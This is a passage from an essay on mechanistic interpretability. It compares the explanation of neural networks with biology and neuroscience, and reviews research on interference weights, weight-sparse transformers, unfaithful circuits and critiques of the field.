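| MELK in cancer | yes | unclear | no | no | unclear | yes | false target |
| Voxelotor | yes | unclear | yes | unclear | no | yes | withdrawn drug |

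Stable effects best separate the successes from the failures. None of the four successes at the top has a "no" in that column, and none of the others has a "yes". This is partly true by definition, since the lac formula counts as a success mainly because it worked in 17 new strains. But stability is still useful to check, because researchers can try an intervention in a few new settings before relying on it in many.

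Biologists knew exactly which protein they were studying in several of the failures, so having clearly identified parts does little to separate the successes from the failures. Having few causes or weak interactions isn't enough for success either. The Runt experiments involved at most three binding sites, but the molecules at those sites changed one another's effects. The limb enhancers contributed separately to gene activity, but deleting one changed the limb only if the mouse had little gene activity to spare. Successes and failures both include advance predictions, as they should, because such predictions expose wrong explanations as well as support right ones.

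The sea urchin is the most encouraging exception. Its genes regulate one another in loops and across tissues, but biologists could still reproduce the pattern of gene activity. They spent decades measuring the interactions and writing a rule for each gene, and they asked only whether genes were on or off. Strong interactions therefore don't necessarily prevent success, if there are few enough of them to measure and the question is coarse enough.

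Voxelotor is an exception in the other direction. The drug acted on the right molecule and raised haemoglobin as intended, but this did not make patients better. Aspirin also fits badly, since doctors used it successfully for decades without knowing what it acted on.

These scores are rough, and they were assigned with the outcomes already known. Ten well-known cases can suggest what to check in a neural network, but they can't establish how much each condition matters.

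Even the lac repressor scored well partly because Razo-Mejia and colleagues weakened the interactions before they tested the theory, by leaving out the natural operon's pump and DNA loops. Interpretability researchers can also try to weaken interactions before they test a theory.

### How networks compare

Networks meet the condition about interventions better than cells do. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers know a network's architecture, training method and every learned weight, and can see all the consequences of any change they make. Researchers can also easily run exact copies of a network on the same text and change one activation in one of them.

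Exact control over a number does not guarantee control over what the number represents. Setting a neuron to zero, for example, is an exact intervention, but it can have side effects, so it is not necessarily clean in the biological sense.

It is less clear that networks have identifiable parts. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. This removes one reason for preferring features, but doesn't show that either neurons or features are the right parts. The parts an autoencoder finds also depend on how many features researchers allow.

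Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think this is a problem only if a network must have a single true set of parts. They compare interpretability to the life sciences, where researchers study cells, organs and whole organisms without deciding that one of these is the real level. A researcher can choose whichever description best supports the prediction or intervention at hand. This is reasonable, but makes testing more important, because researchers can no longer trust a description just for being the natural one.

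Some descriptions are wrong, whatever their purpose. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders, the tools behind attribution graphs, on a small logical model whose steps are known. A transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step routes that gives the same output. This error would hide real steps rather than invent false ones, so it casts little doubt on the "Texas" step in the Dallas example. But if a graph shows only a direct route, researchers should not conclude that the model took no intermediate steps.

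### Connections that do nothing useful

Most networks seem to fail to meet the condition of weak interactions, since their layers all communicate through the same residual stream. A model may have far more features than the stream has dimensions, so two features can be connected merely because their directions overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study by Anthropic researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread, calls such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful.

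The study examines a one-layer transformer. After reading "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model should predict "E". The last token it has read is "IN", and the strongest direct connection from that token promotes "utions". In the training text "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse. Other paths through the model outweigh it. Someone who tried to understand the model by starting with its strongest connections would begin with one that has no useful function.

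The researchers rewrote the model's 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, features and possible outputs. They estimated how much each connection affects the model's predictions, which depends on the connection's strength and on what else is active. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowered the probability of the right next token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats and lowered that probability by about 10%.

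So most of the apparent interactions in this model hardly matter. That helps the search for modules, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, or 17 times the number of weights in the original model. The effects of the connections from "IN" also varied about ten-billion-fold, with no clear gap between important and unimportant ones. The researchers suspect that a better choice of parts would reduce the number of important connections. At present, even a one-layer model's behavior has many causes, although a single prediction may depend mainly on a few.

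### New models without common ancestors

Biologists benefit from common descent. A mouse version of PAX6 can start eye growth in a fly because both animals inherited the gene from a shared ancestor, and experiments on flies can therefore teach biologists about mice. Networks that start training from different random weights inherit nothing from one another. (A model that a company makes by retraining an older one does inherit its circuits, at least to begin with.)

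Similar circuits may still arise independently. Kästner and Crook cite an argument by Cao and Yamins that the harder a task is, the fewer efficient ways there are to do it, so capable networks should work alike. *Interpretability through two lenses* cites evidence that a linear map can often translate one network's internal representations into another's. The circuits in language models partly support this argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B both seem to work out the state before naming its capital, but steering at the line break changes the rhyme in only some models. A new model may use the same steps as an earlier one but carry them out in different locations.

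New models also arrive quickly. The lac repressor was the same protein in 2018 as in 1961, but a company may replace a model before researchers have finished explaining it. Kästner and Crook reply that lessons from one model could speed up work on the next. They add that governments could require some mechanistic explanation before anyone uses a system where failure would be serious, which would slow replacement. But if explanations transfer poorly, researchers would have to redo most of the work for each model.

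Interpretability researchers can meet this condition by deciding to state their predictions before they test them. They have little excuse not to, because they can generate new prompts in minutes, whereas someone who studies mouse limbs has to breed mice.

### Can training make the parts simpler?

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers to try to create the right conditions instead of hoping to find them. They started with a dense network. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually increased the number of zeros.

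The researchers tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything outside the circuit was held at its average activity. Among models that predicted ordinary code equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models'.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening mark and another records whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the string. These neurons and the parts of the head involved have 41 connections to the whole network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to find such a circuit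 without knowing the task in advance.

They were less hopeful about the circuit that counts brackets. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the smaller parts they left out of their description have another 1,217. Even so, their explanation let them predict a way to fool the model. Unclosed opening brackets in a comment before a simple list should make the average that the model relies on too high. As predicted, the model then wrote two closing brackets where one was correct.

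Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both its ability and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the computing requirement "terrible" and describes having to train special models as a downside worth accepting for clean circuits.

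A possible way around this is to use a sparse model to study a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activity between it and an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. Both tasks were very simple, so this is an early sign that the models work alike and not yet a method for explaining large ones.

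### How much of a sparse model is readable?

Small circuits for chosen tasks may be the easiest parts of a model to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* therefore samples nonzero weights from a model's MLP layers and tests when each one matters. The method removes a weight and measures where the model's predictions change most. A second language model then writes a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking".

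To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. They calculate

recovery = 1 − (L<sub>rule</sub> − L<sub>0</sub>) / (L<sub>removed</sub> − L<sub>0</sub>)

L<sub>0</sub> is the normal loss, L<sub>removed</sub> is the loss without the weight, and L<sub>rule</sub> is the loss when the weight acts only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and letting it act only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.002 above normal, recovery is 0.8. The researchers also let the weight act only where the rule does not apply. If this leaves the loss 0.009 above normal, recovery is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 where it applies and at most 0.25 where it does not, and if it applies to no more than half of the text.

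Many rules passed when tested on the text they were drawn from. The researchers then tested each rule on ten new text samples and counted only the rules whose average score was reliably good.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design | 13.2% | 1.5% |
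| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The table is a good argument for fixing explanations before testing them. On the original text, the sparse story model looks less than twice as readable as the dense one, but on new text the ratio is more than six. Sparse training clearly helps, but it does not make most nonzero weights readable, although about a quarter of those with large effects passed. A successful rule also identifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

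### Circuits the model does not use

A circuit can look simple because the search oversimplified it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that some don't accurately reflect how the model works. In one test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The examples used to find the circuit always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's.

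Drori repeated the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. On new sentences where both names had the same gender, the whole model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they relied on the second name. The search had found a way to get the right answers using the model's parts, but not the way the model normally got them.

The search could even find a circuit for a nonsense task that the model had never learned. Drori looked for a circuit that would follow sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". About 30 nodes were enough to do this more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Thirty nodes is a very small circuit, because each node is a single neuron or channel.

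Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that sparse training may still be promising. Part of the problem may be that Drori replaced removed activity with zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing it with its average, as Gao's group did. A commenter suggests a stricter test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which parts outside it to remove. A circuit that relied on removed parts cancelling each other out would probably fail this test. Researchers who try to make circuits ever smaller need such a test, because otherwise they reward their search method for leaving parts out, even parts that the model uses.

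### Are neural networks too complex?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that looking for small mechanisms is the wrong way to study a complex system, because it has a huge number of parts with many weak connections and behaves in ways that its parts do not. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow every molecule of air, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of every neuron.

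They also doubt that anyone can compress a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to understand. If a few simple rules could do the model's job, engineers would not need the model. A summary has to leave out unusual cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. As evidence, they list methods that disappointed researchers, including sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision. Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the network.

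Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. They note that removing whole layers often changes a model's behaviour only slightly, and take this as a sign that organization matters more than individual components.

Kästner and Crook answer an earlier version of the objection about complexity. They reply that researchers don't have to examine billions of parameters one by one, because the same patterns recur. For example, curves look much the same at every angle, so one short description of the curve detectors covers 50,000 parameters. This reply is weaker for a model's knowledge of facts, since knowing how it stores one person's birthplace doesn't reveal anyone else's.

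Williams and colleagues argue that a mechanism doesn't have to be small. In biology, a heart is part of a mechanism, and so are its cells and the channels in their membranes. On this view, a pattern spread over many neurons can also be part of a mechanism, and representation engineering is a way of studying mechanisms at a larger scale. Weather forecasting supports their point because it works with parts of a useful size. Forecasters ignore molecules but calculate how neighbouring regions of air exchange heat and moisture.

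This answers the charge that interpretability must start from the smallest parts, but it leaves the problem of unusual cases. Sometimes a mechanism reveals such a case. Kästner and Crook describe how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. No one had expected this from ordinary testing, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Finding one such weakness is useful, but it does not show how many others remain.

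In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott judged that interpretability had produced almost no returns. That looks too harsh by late 2026, because tools that read a model's activity have helped Anthropic find faulty training data. Those tools did not trace circuits, however, so this success is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended than to what they criticized. Gao and colleagues, who study very small parts of models, also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

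Woodward treats the choice of scale as something to settle by experiment. Relationships between large-scale quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, are sometimes more stable than those between small-scale ones. The conditions for success therefore apply to any proposed set of parts, including weights, features and patterns across a whole layer. If the small parts of a model interact strongly but a few larger patterns do not, researchers should work with the patterns.

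### Retina, birdsong and cortex

Different parts of the same brain can require different approaches. In The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026), the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky recalls studying how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. In the retina, Ölveczky could follow signals from the cells that detect light to the cells that send information to the brain. In the finch, signals passed from one specialized region to the next. Each computation turned out to be a series of simpler ones, and the properties of the neurons and their connections explained every step.

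Ölveczky then moved on to the cortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, and found that the approach no longer worked so well. Many complex behaviours have been hard to explain this way, and Ölveczky thinks that neuroscientists may need a new idea of what it means to understand them. In a commentary on studying the brain as a complex system, Druckmann and Rust accept that they need better theories of distributed activity. But they defend experiments on single elements, which can reveal interesting phenomena even when the element belongs to a larger system.

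The retina and the song regions are more like Simon's rooms, since a researcher can study one stage without knowing everything about the others. A language model may contain some circuits that are easy to study separately and others that are not. Copying a repeated word takes two kinds of attention head that act in order, while recalling one fact can involve many neurons that also do other things. Success in explaining the copying circuit is therefore weak evidence that the same approach will work for facts.

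The cortex is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the missing steps may be in cells that nobody recorded. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial neural network, so missing recordings can't explain a failure to divide one of its behaviours into simpler steps. The researchers may have chosen the wrong parts, or there may be no simple steps to find.
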